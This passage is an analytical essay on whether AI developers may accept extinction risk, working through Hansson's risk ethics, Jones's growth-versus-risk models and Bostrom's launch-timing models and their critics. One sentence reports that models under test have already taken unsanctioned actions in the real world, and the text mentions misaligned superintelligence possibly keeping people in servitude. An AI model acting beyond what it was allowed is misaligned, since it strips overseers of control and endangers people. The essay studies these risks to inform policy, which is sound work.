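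Hansson's own account may supply those reasons. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he argues that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Traffic roughly meets that condition, since almost everyone a lorry might hit also eats food that lorries deliver, and most drivers face about as much danger from others as they create.

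The defender can point out that cures developed with AI could reach people everywhere. The danger is also shared unusually fairly, since an AI executive would die with everyone else, while the owner of a chemical plant can live far away from it. But Hansson's condition also requires the arrangement to benefit the people it puts at risk. It might benefit a dying patient but not a healthy child, depending on the odds and on how much safer a delay would make the technology. The risk also isn't mutual, because a few companies create it and nearly everyone else creates none in return.

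Public control also helps make ordinary risks tolerable. Legislatures set speed limits, voters can replace the legislators, and courts can order careless drivers to pay damages. Bove reports that the Trump administration had instead tried to scrap most state-level AI rules, while China and the European Union took a harder line. A defender could call that a democratic choice, since Americans elected the administration, and elected governments may legitimately make unpopular decisions. But licensing a factory doesn't give a government the right to poison a river in the next country, and people outside the United States had no vote on American AI policy.

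Voters can also change their minds about a road, but a public that agreed to a dangerous AI project could not withdraw its agreement after extinction. It would need to be able to refuse at each stage before the risk became serious, which requires somebody with the power to stop the next model.

Governments have risked everyone's lives in the past without asking them. Häggström gives the example of the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945. Beforehand, some physicists were not entirely certain that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Their technical report called further work on the question "highly desirable", but the test went ahead. He compares this with OpenAI's decision to go ahead with GPT-4. OpenAI's report concluded that the model probably could not yet replicate itself and gather resources, but that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks".

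The parallel is slightly weaker than it looks, because the physicists' report is dated 1946 and so we can't tell from it exactly what they thought before the test. The test is a poor precedent for the companies in any case. The bomb's makers worked in secret during a world war, and even though they asked nobody, it doesn't follow that they had the right not to ask. Hans Bethe also maintained that ignition was impossible, so an executive who believes there is a 10 percent chance of killing everyone cannot appeal to his example.

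## Weigh economic gains against the risk

A legitimate authority deciding on everyone's behalf whether to go ahead with superintelligence would need to know what people stood to gain. AI executives promise enormous wealth and an end to most disease, and economists can compare such gains with a chance of extinction. In the best-known model, the size of the economic boom matters surprisingly little compared with AI's effect on the death rate.

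### What the leaders promise

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, makes the most detailed promises in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years of its arrival. That progress would include treatments for nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95 percent or more in cancer deaths, cures for most mental illness and a doubling of the human lifespan to 150. He calls these guesses and expects many details to be wrong.

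Amodei is less sure about the economic gains. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20 percent a year in the developing world, which would raise incomes there about sixfold in a decade. He says this won't happen by default, and that he is less confident about AI reducing inequality than about AI inventing things. When he returned to the subject in his January 2026 essay, he wrote that he had suggested sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year might be possible, but he did not mention that the 20 percent was a dream scenario for poor countries.

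Other forecasts are higher still. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of 30 percent or more annual growth, and a post endorsed by Elon Musk about "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman predicts that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that researchers might do a decade's work in a year or even a month. He proposes solving alignment first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. If companies followed that order, there would be much less extinction risk to weigh against the benefits.

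In October 2026 Altman told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. The examples quoted by Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*, are hacks, scams and misuse, not the gamble with everyone's lives that the remark seems to admit. *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he rejected catastrophic risks and loss of control in the same interview. His argument is reasonable for scams, since people recover from them.

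### Why extra wealth is worth less and less

An extra $1,000 a year transforms the life of someone who lives on $2,000, but a millionaire would hardly notice it. Economists call this *diminishing returns to consumption*, where consumption means the goods and services a person uses. The *coefficient of relative risk aversion* measures how quickly the returns diminish. When someone's consumption doubles, the value of her next dollar falls to a half of what it was if the coefficient is 1, to a quarter if it is 2, and to an eighth if it is 3. The name refers to risk because a person who gets little from extra money has little reason to gamble what she already has to win more.

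With a coefficient of 1, which economists call *log utility*, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. With a coefficient of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this idea to AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which an economics journal published in 2024, writes the coefficient as γ and a person's well-being in a year as

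u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1.

Here c is consumption, with today's American average set to 1. Being dead counts as zero, and the constant ū determines how much better it is to be alive.

To choose ū, Jones starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers treat as the value of preventing one death. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. A year of life at today's standard of living therefore scores 6. If γ is 2, ū has to be 7, and the formula becomes

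u(c) = 7 − 1/c.

The average American scores 6 out of a possible 7, so infinite wealth would improve her life by only a sixth. If γ is 3, the maximum score is 6.5 and infinite wealth would improve her life by a twelfth.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's simpler model, an AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, five times the long-run American rate, but carries some chance of killing everyone in each year it runs. People can switch it off whenever they like and keep the wealth. They should run it for another year as long as

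g ≥ δ × v(c),

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly extinction risk, and v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. That value is 6 today, and it rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money.

| Coefficient (γ) | Best length of use at 1% yearly risk | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk | Best length of use at 2% yearly risk |
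|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% | None |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% | None |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% | None |

At a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, people should stop building AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Under log utility, consumption must rise 55-fold to reach that point, and people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. With a relative risk aversion coefficient of 2, consumption only has to rise 57 percent. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, the threshold falls to five years of consumption. A year of life is already worth six, so people should never start building AI at that level of risk.

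For an average American, the same inequality means that each percentage point of yearly extinction risk has to bring at least six points of growth, or even the first year isn't worth it. Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10 percent in a decade is about 1 percent a year, which would require growth of at least 6 percent. Paul Christiano's 4 percent for the coming year doesn't refer to extinction, but an extinction risk that high would require 24 percent growth.

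In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, published by SIEPR, his research institute at Stanford, Jones cautions that none of his results is a prediction or a recommendation. The one-in-three result is still easy to misquote as an economist's approval of that gamble. Jones says he made up the 1 and 2 percent to show how sharply the answer changes between them.

The simple model also favors AI because its economy stops growing whenever the AI is off. A follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. In one case this cuts the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, and in another the optimal time falls to zero.

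### The largest one-time risk worth taking

Jones's second model fits the public debate better, because leaders usually give one probability for the whole transition to advanced AI. Society either adopts the AI for good or never does. If it adopts, everyone dies immediately with probability δ, and otherwise people enjoy the benefits from then on. Write W₀ for total welfare without AI and W₁ for total welfare with AI if nothing goes wrong. Since extinction scores zero, adopting is better on average if

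(1 − δ) × W₁ > W₀, which means δ < 1 − W₀/W₁.

The right-hand side is the cutoff, the highest extinction risk worth accepting. It corresponds to Scott Aaronson's Faust parameter, except that Jones calculates it from assumptions about welfare, whereas Aaronson reported his own feelings.

Total welfare is the sum of every future year's well-being, with later years counting for less. In Jones's main case, their weight falls by 2 percent a year. One point of that is the ordinary death rate, and the other is a preference for the present, after allowing for births. With a coefficient of 2, ordinary growth of 2 percent and AI growth of 10 percent, the sums are

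W₀ = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325

W₁ = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7

cutoff = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9 percent.

The 350 is what people would have if they were infinitely rich from the first day, and the amount subtracted is what they lose because their wealth is finite. With ordinary growth that loss is only 25, which leaves them at 325. Even infinite consumption would therefore raise the cutoff only to 1 − 325/350, or 7.1 percent.

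Better health has a much larger effect. If AI also halves the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200. The weight of future years then falls by 1.5 percent a year, the ceiling on total welfare rises from 350 to 467, and the cutoff rises to 29 percent. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra dollars do, and they are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as the risk of dying.

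| Coefficient (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The top row shows why the choice of coefficient matters so much. With a coefficient of 1 or less, any chance of survival, however small, justifies a gamble on infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and says much of the economics literature assumes coefficients above 1. He is partly choosing an assumption because he likes its results, but a formula is probably wrong if it justifies accepting a 99 percent chance of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption.

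### Where the leaders' figures fall

With a coefficient of 2 or 3, a 10 percent extinction risk is too high if AI only makes people rich, even infinitely rich, but well within the acceptable range if AI also halves the death rate. Whether Hubinger's estimate of over 10 percent is acceptable therefore depends on the assumptions. The same is true of the 4.75 percent median that specialists gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament. With AI-driven growth of 10 percent and no health benefits, a 4.75 percent risk is barely acceptable at a coefficient of 2 and too high at 3.

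Even if all of Amodei's 25 percent were extinction, the risk would be acceptable in Jones's model at a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 or 3, as long as AI halved the death rate. But many of the bad futures in that 25 percent would leave people alive, and the model doesn't account for them. It scores extinction as zero and survival as the full benefit of AI. Life under a permanent dictatorship would fit neither score, and might be bad enough to fall below zero.

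Two people who agree on the danger can therefore disagree about whether to build without either being careless or callous. They differ mostly in how much they expect AI to extend people's lives. Raising the growth forecast from 10 percent to 30 or 100 does little to justify a 10 percent risk of extinction. Showing that AI will keep people alive much longer would be a stronger defense.

The defender also can't claim the benefits of transformative AI while assuming the risks of an ordinary technology. Jones points out that the AI most likely to transform living standards is also the most likely to be dangerous. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology with near-zero extinction risk, it probably won't bring 10 percent growth or 200-year lifespans either.

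### Cures that would have come anyway

The 29 percent cutoff assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at 1 percent a year for ever, which favours AI. But the cures Amodei describes in his own essay are ones that human biologists would have found in the next 50 to 100 years, and he notes that cancer death rates are already falling by about 2 percent a year. If ordinary medicine halved the death rate after 50 years, the same formula would give a cutoff of about 20 percent. If it took 100 years, the cutoff would be about 26 percent. A 10 percent risk is still below both cutoffs.

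The assumption matters much more for people who care about the distant future. In Jones's main case, a century from now has about 14 percent of the weight of the present. When he raises that to 58 percent, the cutoff at a coefficient of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI brings infinite consumption but no health benefits. The cutoff approaches zero as the discount disappears, because extinction would destroy a very long future in which people would have become rich anyway.

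If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, which seems to justify almost any gamble for the sake of future generations. Part of the increase comes from holding the birth rate constant, so that a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. When Jones instead fixes the number of births and doubles the length of each life, the most that people should risk is 50 percent. The difference between 91 and 50 percent is large, although Jones presents the result as a sign that population growth is not important to the argument.

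Most of the rest comes from assuming that medicine would never halve the death rate without AI. If it would do so in 50 years, the 91 percent falls to about 22 percent, and if it would take 100 years, to about 39 percent. Both figures are still high, but anyone who takes the long view will care far less about a delay of decades than about a permanent loss.

### Who gets the gains

In Jones's model, everyone consumes the same amount, so everyone shares equally in the boom. In reality, everyone would bear the risk of extinction, while the profits might go to a few. Amodei predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He worries about an unemployed or very low-paid "underclass" and imagines personal fortunes well into the trillions of dollars.

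Suppose AI growth of 10 percent reached only a tenth of the population, and everyone else had the ordinary 2 percent. With a coefficient of 2 and no health benefits, the cutoff would fall from 4.9 percent to 0.5 percent. If the other nine-tenths became poorer, it would be lower still. A government could prevent much of this by taxing the winners, which Amodei supports, but an AI company can't promise that a government will.

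Another of the better arguments for building AI is that poor people gain most from growth. Someone who consumes about $20,000 a year, half the American average, scores only 5 out of 7 today. Her cutoff is 10 percent even if AI does nothing for her health, and most people in the world live on less than $20,000. A cautious decision made in California could deny them something they would reasonably choose.

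However, the formula shouldn't be applied to the lowest incomes. With a coefficient of 2, it gives a negative score to anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year. That implies billions of people would be better off dead, which most of them would deny. The argument also works only if the growth reaches poor countries, and Amodei says he is hopeful but not confident that it will.

Someone who consumes a thousand times the American average gains almost nothing from consuming more. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the highest extinction risk that person should accept for 10 percent growth without health benefits is about 1 in 20,000. A very rich executive who accepts a 10 percent risk must therefore be hoping for a longer life, thinking of other people's gains, or unusually willing to gamble. SIEPR quotes Jones as saying that entrepreneurs who design AI "may not have the average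 person's risk tolerance", so they may take gambles that most people would refuse.

### Extinction compared with the same number of deaths

Jones treats a 10 percent chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person has a 10 percent chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that counting it as worse would lower the cutoffs. Anyone who prefers the risk of extinction to the certain deaths has to disregard what would be lost only if everyone died, such as families, languages and unfinished work that survivors could carry on.

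The model doesn't include a value for how much worse extinction is than the welfare loss it counts, so nobody can correct the cutoffs precisely. If someone considers extinction twice as bad as that loss, a rough correction is to count the loss as 2W₁ instead of W₁. At a coefficient of 2, with 10 percent growth and halved mortality, this halves the cutoff from 29 percent to 14.5 percent. That is still above 10 percent, but no longer by much once we account for ordinary medical progress.

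### How much to spend on making AI safer

Building AI at a risk below the cutoff is better than never having it, but it may be much worse than building safer AI. Jones says his model leaves out safety spending and the option to delay until the risk can't be reduced any further, and he writes that calculations like his apply only after that point.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will develop AI regardless and asks how much it would be worth paying to make it less dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's economic output per person. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a death rate of roughly 0.3 percent. He uses the comparison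 to show that people do make sacrifices of that size, without claiming that this was the right amount.

His baseline is a 1 percent extinction risk over a decade, a tenth of Hubinger's estimate. He assumes that spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk, and that unlimited spending could remove half. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk to 0.67 percent. This calculation counts only people alive now. Giving some weight to one future generation of the same size raises the best spending level to 29.5 percent of GDP a year.

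These inputs are guesses, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values, including extinction risks from zero to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third it was generally zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. When he allowed risks up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent and the share of runs with no spending fell to about an eighth.

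Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove even a very small extinction risk. The faster AI makes the economy grow, the more consumption the planner would give up, because a richer future leaves more to lose. Executives who promise a spectacular future therefore also give a reason to spend more on protecting it.

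In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His minimum of 1 percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, and the simulation average would be about $2.5 trillion. He suggests a tax on the chips that run AI as one way to pay for safety research.

The weakest part of this calculation is its assumption about how much safety the money would buy. Covid restrictions worked by keeping people apart, and no comparably simple measure is known to make a superintelligence safe. Jones finds that the best amount to spend would be zero if spending were only a fifth as effective as in his baseline. But that does little to excuse an AI company that believes the risk is 10 percent. If money can reduce the risk, the company and its rivals should be spending far more on safety, and if it can't, the case for building the system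 is weaker.

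## Weigh longer lives against the risk and against waiting

In Jones's model, the best reason to accept a risk of extinction is that AI might help people live longer. Nick Bostrom takes that reason much further in his February 2026 paper comparing superintelligence to heart surgery, where he assumes that superintelligence could more or less end ageing. In his simplest calculation, launching it is the better choice at any extinction risk below 97 percent, but that calculation leaves out the option of waiting. When he includes that option, the best choice is often to wait for months or years.

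Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which is called a *person-affecting view*. On this view, extinction is bad because it kills the people alive at the time, and the loss of everyone who might have been born later doesn't count.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom estimates that without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left to live. He gets this by rounding the difference between global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30. He then assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that constant risk, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007).

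Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years of life, and never launching gives 40. Launching is therefore better if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1 percent.

If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3 percent. The general formula in Bostrom's paper is

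x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. When the yearly risk is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years give an m₀ of 1/40 and an m₁ of 1/1,400. The terms q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after the launch, and they cancel out if the two are equal. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises from 97.1 to 98.6 percent. If success adds only 20 years, the same doubling raises the limit from 33.3 to 66.7 percent.

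Bostrom told a critic that he had picked a life expectancy of 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", but the exact number isn't very important, since 400 years would still give a limit of 90 percent. The limit depends much more on the simple model valuing a year of life in the distant future as highly as next year. If people discount each future year by 3 percent, a 1,400-year life expectancy is worth only about 33 years, and a 40-year one about 18. The limit then falls from 97 percent to 44 percent.

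These limits apply only to the risk of extinction. Bostrom suggests that the tolerable probability of a misaligned superintelligence could be even higher, plausibly up to 100 percent on his assumptions, because some people might survive it. This argument holds only if the survivors' lives are worth living. Several readers objected that an AI, or the people who control it, could keep others in permanent servitude, and the model has no score for a life worse than death.

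### Why "now or never" is the wrong comparison

The 97 percent figure means only that launching gives people a longer average life than never launching, and those are rarely the only two choices. In the discussion under his paper on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom replied that it would be "highly misleading" to call such a risk acceptable.

Suppose the risk is 50 percent today, and safety research halves it every year. On Bostrom's assumptions, the average person can expect

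- 40 more years if nobody ever launches superintelligence
- 700 more years if somebody launches it today
- about 1,230 more years if somebody launches it in 3.9 years, when the risk has fallen to about 3 percent.

Launching today is more than 17 times better than never launching, but it gives up over 500 years of expected life compared with waiting. Anyone who defends a launch at 10 percent risk has to show it is better than launching later at a lower risk, which is much harder than showing it is better than a permanent ban.

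### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom's timing model starts with an extinction risk p₀ if the launch happens today, and assumes that safety work removes the same fraction g of the remaining risk each year. He converts g to a continuous rate, r = −ln(1 − g), so that the risk after t years is p₀ × e^(−rt). The launch date that gives people the most expected years of life is

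t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

In the model, it is best to launch immediately if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Otherwise it is best to wait until the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). When safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, that threshold is about 19 percent. The best wait is then 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50 percent, and zero if it starts at 15 percent.

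| Share of risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

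Bostrom's table mistakenly gives 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader who rebuilt the model found the error, and the formula gives the corrected figure.

The waits are short when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. If safety research achieves nothing, launching is still the best choice in the model even at a 95 percent risk. The waits are longest between these extremes, when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily.

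Bostrom then adds three refinements in turn. Discounting future years by 3 percent makes the distant reward less valuable and usually lengthens the wait. Assuming that life will be twice as good after a successful launch shortens it. The third is risk aversion about length of life, which means that ten extra years are worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. He sets its strength at 0.26, a typical value from health economics. Someone this risk-averse with 40 years left would refuse a coin flip between dying now and living 80 more years, and would accept only if winning gave her more than about 102.

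The next table shows the effect of each refinement when safety work removes 10 percent of the risk a year.

| Version of the model | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | At once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With discounting and life twice as good | At once | At once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
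| With all three refinements | At once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Even the most cautious of these waits ends in a dangerous launch. With all three refinements and an initial risk of 80 percent, humanity waits twelve and a half years and then launches with a risk of 21 percent. With an initial risk of 20 percent, it launches with a risk of 18 percent.

### A short pause once the system exists

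The models so far assume that somebody could launch superintelligence today and that safety research advances at a constant rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions in a more elaborate version. Before the system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have it, they can study it directly and use it for safety work, so they learn much faster until they have made the easy discoveries.

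In one scenario, the system already exists, and safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. In the model, the best time to launch is immediately if the initial risk is 1 percent, after 3.6 months if it is 5 percent, after 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent, and after 6.3 years if it is 80 percent or more.

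The lengths of these pauses come largely from Bostrom's inputs. He assumes that safety research slows after exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, and the best time to launch in his model is usually one of those moments. Nobody knows how long a burst of rapid safety progress would last, or whether there would be one. The model does support the more general conclusion that pausing makes sense while research is still reducing the risk quickly.

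Bostrom's practical advice is to develop the capability quickly, then be ready to slow down before using it widely, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally be five years away, the risk is 20 percent, and safety work removes only 5 percent of that risk a year until the system exists. Under the model, the best plan is to build the system immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

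This argument for speed depends on the assumption that the danger begins at launch. Models under test have already taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, so a far more capable system might cause the catastrophe while researchers were still studying it. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch, but he expects his reasoning to apply to a gradual process too. It applies less well if building the system is the most dangerous step.

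He also models safety tests in which a system's chance of failing each test equals its actual risk. A system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times out of ten, and one with a 20 percent risk passes eight times out of ten, so a single pass barely distinguishes them. Testing still improves the decision by allowing an earlier launch after good results and a later one after bad results. But across his eight scenarios, the average risk at launch is still between 4 and 21 percent.

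### A check against the number of deaths

A much simpler calculation gives a rough idea of what a year's delay is worth. About 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.78 percent of the 8 billion people alive. Extinction would kill all 8 billion. If success would have prevented those 62 million deaths, a year's delay saves more lives than it costs when

fall in extinction risk > 62 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.78 percentage points.

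Suppose the risk is 10 percent and another year of safety work would reduce it to 9 percent. Waiting would save 80 million expected lives and lose 62 million, so it would be worthwhile. If the extra year reduced the risk only to 9.5 percent, waiting would save 40 million, which is fewer than the 62 million lost.

The main assumption, that a successful launch would end all deaths at once, is very optimistic about AI, since some people would still die in accidents or refuse treatment. If superintelligence could prevent only half of all deaths, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the extinction risk by 0.39 percentage points. A lag between the launch and the cures matters less than one might expect, because delaying the launch by a year would still delay the cures by a year.

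The calculation also treats every death as equally bad, regardless of age, and assumes that the delay has no other effects. It ignores the chance that the launch would have failed anyway, in which case launching earlier would not have saved the people who died during the delay. Correcting for that at a 10 percent risk lowers the threshold from 0.78 to 0.70 points.

A fall of 0.70 percentage points from 10 percent removes 7 percent of the risk. An executive who puts the risk at 10 percent, and believes a year of safety work would remove more than 7 percent of that risk, should therefore prefer a year's delay even if she cares only about people alive today, provided the whole industry waits. If she thinks the work would remove less, she has little reason to reassure the public by citing her safety team. The case for waiting is much weaker at a starting risk of 1 percent, because a year's work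 would have to remove more than three-quarters of it.

This check also shows that Bostrom's tables are biased towards haste. To give people 40 more years on average, he assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year. That would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people's risk of death is low now and rises as they age, so a constant rate gets the average remaining lifespan right but greatly exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay.

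The difference can reverse the answer. Under Bostrom's basic formula, it is best to launch immediately if the initial risk is 10 percent and safety work removes 10 percent of it a year. If we replace his death rate with 0.78 percent, it is best to wait about four and a half years, until the risk has fallen to about 6 percent. The best wait is actually slightly shorter, because people alive today would die at a higher rate as they aged, but that rate would probably take decades to reach 2.5 percent.

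A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has even less reason to hurry, because she already has the low risk of death that Bostrom expects superintelligence to provide. A few years' delay barely reduces her life expectancy, as long as the treatments arrive before she is old. If she cares only about length of life, she should want to wait while the risk from AI is still falling.

Medicine could also lower the risk of dying while waiting, even without superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, people who became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years could wait 50 years for safer AI at about the same risk of death as waiting ten years now. Critics complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though he admits it could greatly change the best date. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a longer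 wait, but said that progress so far had been slow.

### Whether the paper is open about its assumptions

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that Bostrom's moral framework settles the answer in advance, because if only living people matter, and only superintelligence can save them from old age, they should obviously gamble almost everything on it. Habryka pointed out that earlier generations could have reasoned the same way. By the now-or-never formula, medieval Europeans should have accepted a 90 percent chance of human extinction, and so of none of us being born, for a 10 percent chance of living 1,400 years.

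Bostrom replied that the restriction to existing people is in the paper's title. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it might be part of a more complex view and is therefore worth working out. Philosophers often study one principle at a time, and his best-known earlier papers took the same approach to the opposite view, which gives great weight to future generations.

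That is a good defence of Bostrom's calculations, but a weaker defence of how he describes them. He calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for superintelligence without adding that the analogy holds only if we ignore future people. In his working paper, he writes that it "becomes clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, whereas in the LessWrong version he writes that this "becomes plausible".

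In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Häggström, who compared Sam Altman to a reckless taxi driver, calls Bostrom's statement of scope a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown his conclusions whenever someone objects to them. Häggström argues that researchers are responsible for what they publish now and what they postpone, especially when the postponed work may come too late. He also worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage Dario Amodei to press ahead.

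Häggström is right that Bostrom's paper sometimes recommends an immediate launch at 95 percent risk. In the basic timing model, however, that recommendation appears only when safety research makes no progress, and it disappears once Bostrom discounts future years by 3 percent. Häggström's criticism of Bostrom's priorities is harder to answer. Bostrom wrote in his LessWrong introduction that he had planned to include an analysis based on minimising existential risk, but had left it for future work "which might never get done".

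### What people want besides longer lives

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that Bostrom's calculation leaves out much of what people care about, including their children's happiness, the world not ending and, for some, living in a world they can understand. In Kulveit's view, Bostrom treats humanity as a patient whose surgery a social planner schedules without asking what the patient wants.

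Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the options. He accepted that people have such wishes, but argued that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while the grandchildren may want a faster launch for their grandparents' sake. His only response to the wish that the world should not end was that it belongs in the analysis he had set aside.

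The cancelling argument works reasonably well among people alive today. It fails for people who hope to have descendants, because those descendants don't exist yet and can't want superintelligence sooner for our sake. Häggström, for example, says he cares about future generations. Even a view that counts only living people could include this preference, because a living person holds it.

Some evidence suggests that Bostrom's results are far from what people say they want. In his simplest model, an extinction risk of up to 33 percent is acceptable if success adds 20 years of life, but half of the Australians surveyed in 2025 refused even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe for a similar gain. Häggström expects that most people asked whether they would accept some risk of an AI apocalypse for a life of 1,000 years would think the question absurd.

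Bostrom notes that people may misjudge their interests or give the answer they think sounds respectable. He also warns against assuming that old people have had enough of life. In one American study, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That suggests many people want to live longer than others assume. But it doesn't show that they would risk everyone else's life for it, and Häggström regards overriding people's stated wishes as paternalism. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

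Another LessWrong reader asked whether anyone would accept a different bargain, killing 97 percent of humanity for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. In the simple model, this is equivalent to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the two bargains distribute the benefits differently. Both distinctions are reasonable, but they show that adding up years of life can't settle the question alone. Unlike extinction, the reader's bargain would also leave about 240 million people who could have children.

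### Counting people not yet born

The person-affecting view is attractive partly because it seems odd to say that a person who never exists has lost anything. It also prevents possible people from outweighing everyone alive. If the future might contain trillions of lives, giving each of them full weight could make the deaths of billions of living people seem negligible.

Habryka tests the view with a case in which everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily until death. He is confident that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe. Yet nothing would be wrong under a calculation that counts only the welfare of existing people, provided they did stay happy. Bostrom replied, correctly, that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people in the distant future, but a government can care less about future people and still care whether there are any.

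Giving future people some weight has a large effect on the value of delay. If F is the number of future people who would live unless humanity went extinct, and each counts as much as a person alive today, a year's delay is worthwhile when

fall in extinction risk > 62 million ÷ (8 billion + F).

| Future people counted | Fall in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| None | 0.78 percentage points |
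| 8 billion | 0.39 points |
| 80 billion | 0.07 points |
| 10 million billion | 0.0000006 points |

The last row uses Bostrom's own earlier work. He wrote in a 2013 paper, quoted by Häggström, that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. This implies a future of at least 10 million billion lives. Someone who accepted that estimate would delay superintelligence for a year for almost any measurable improvement in safety.

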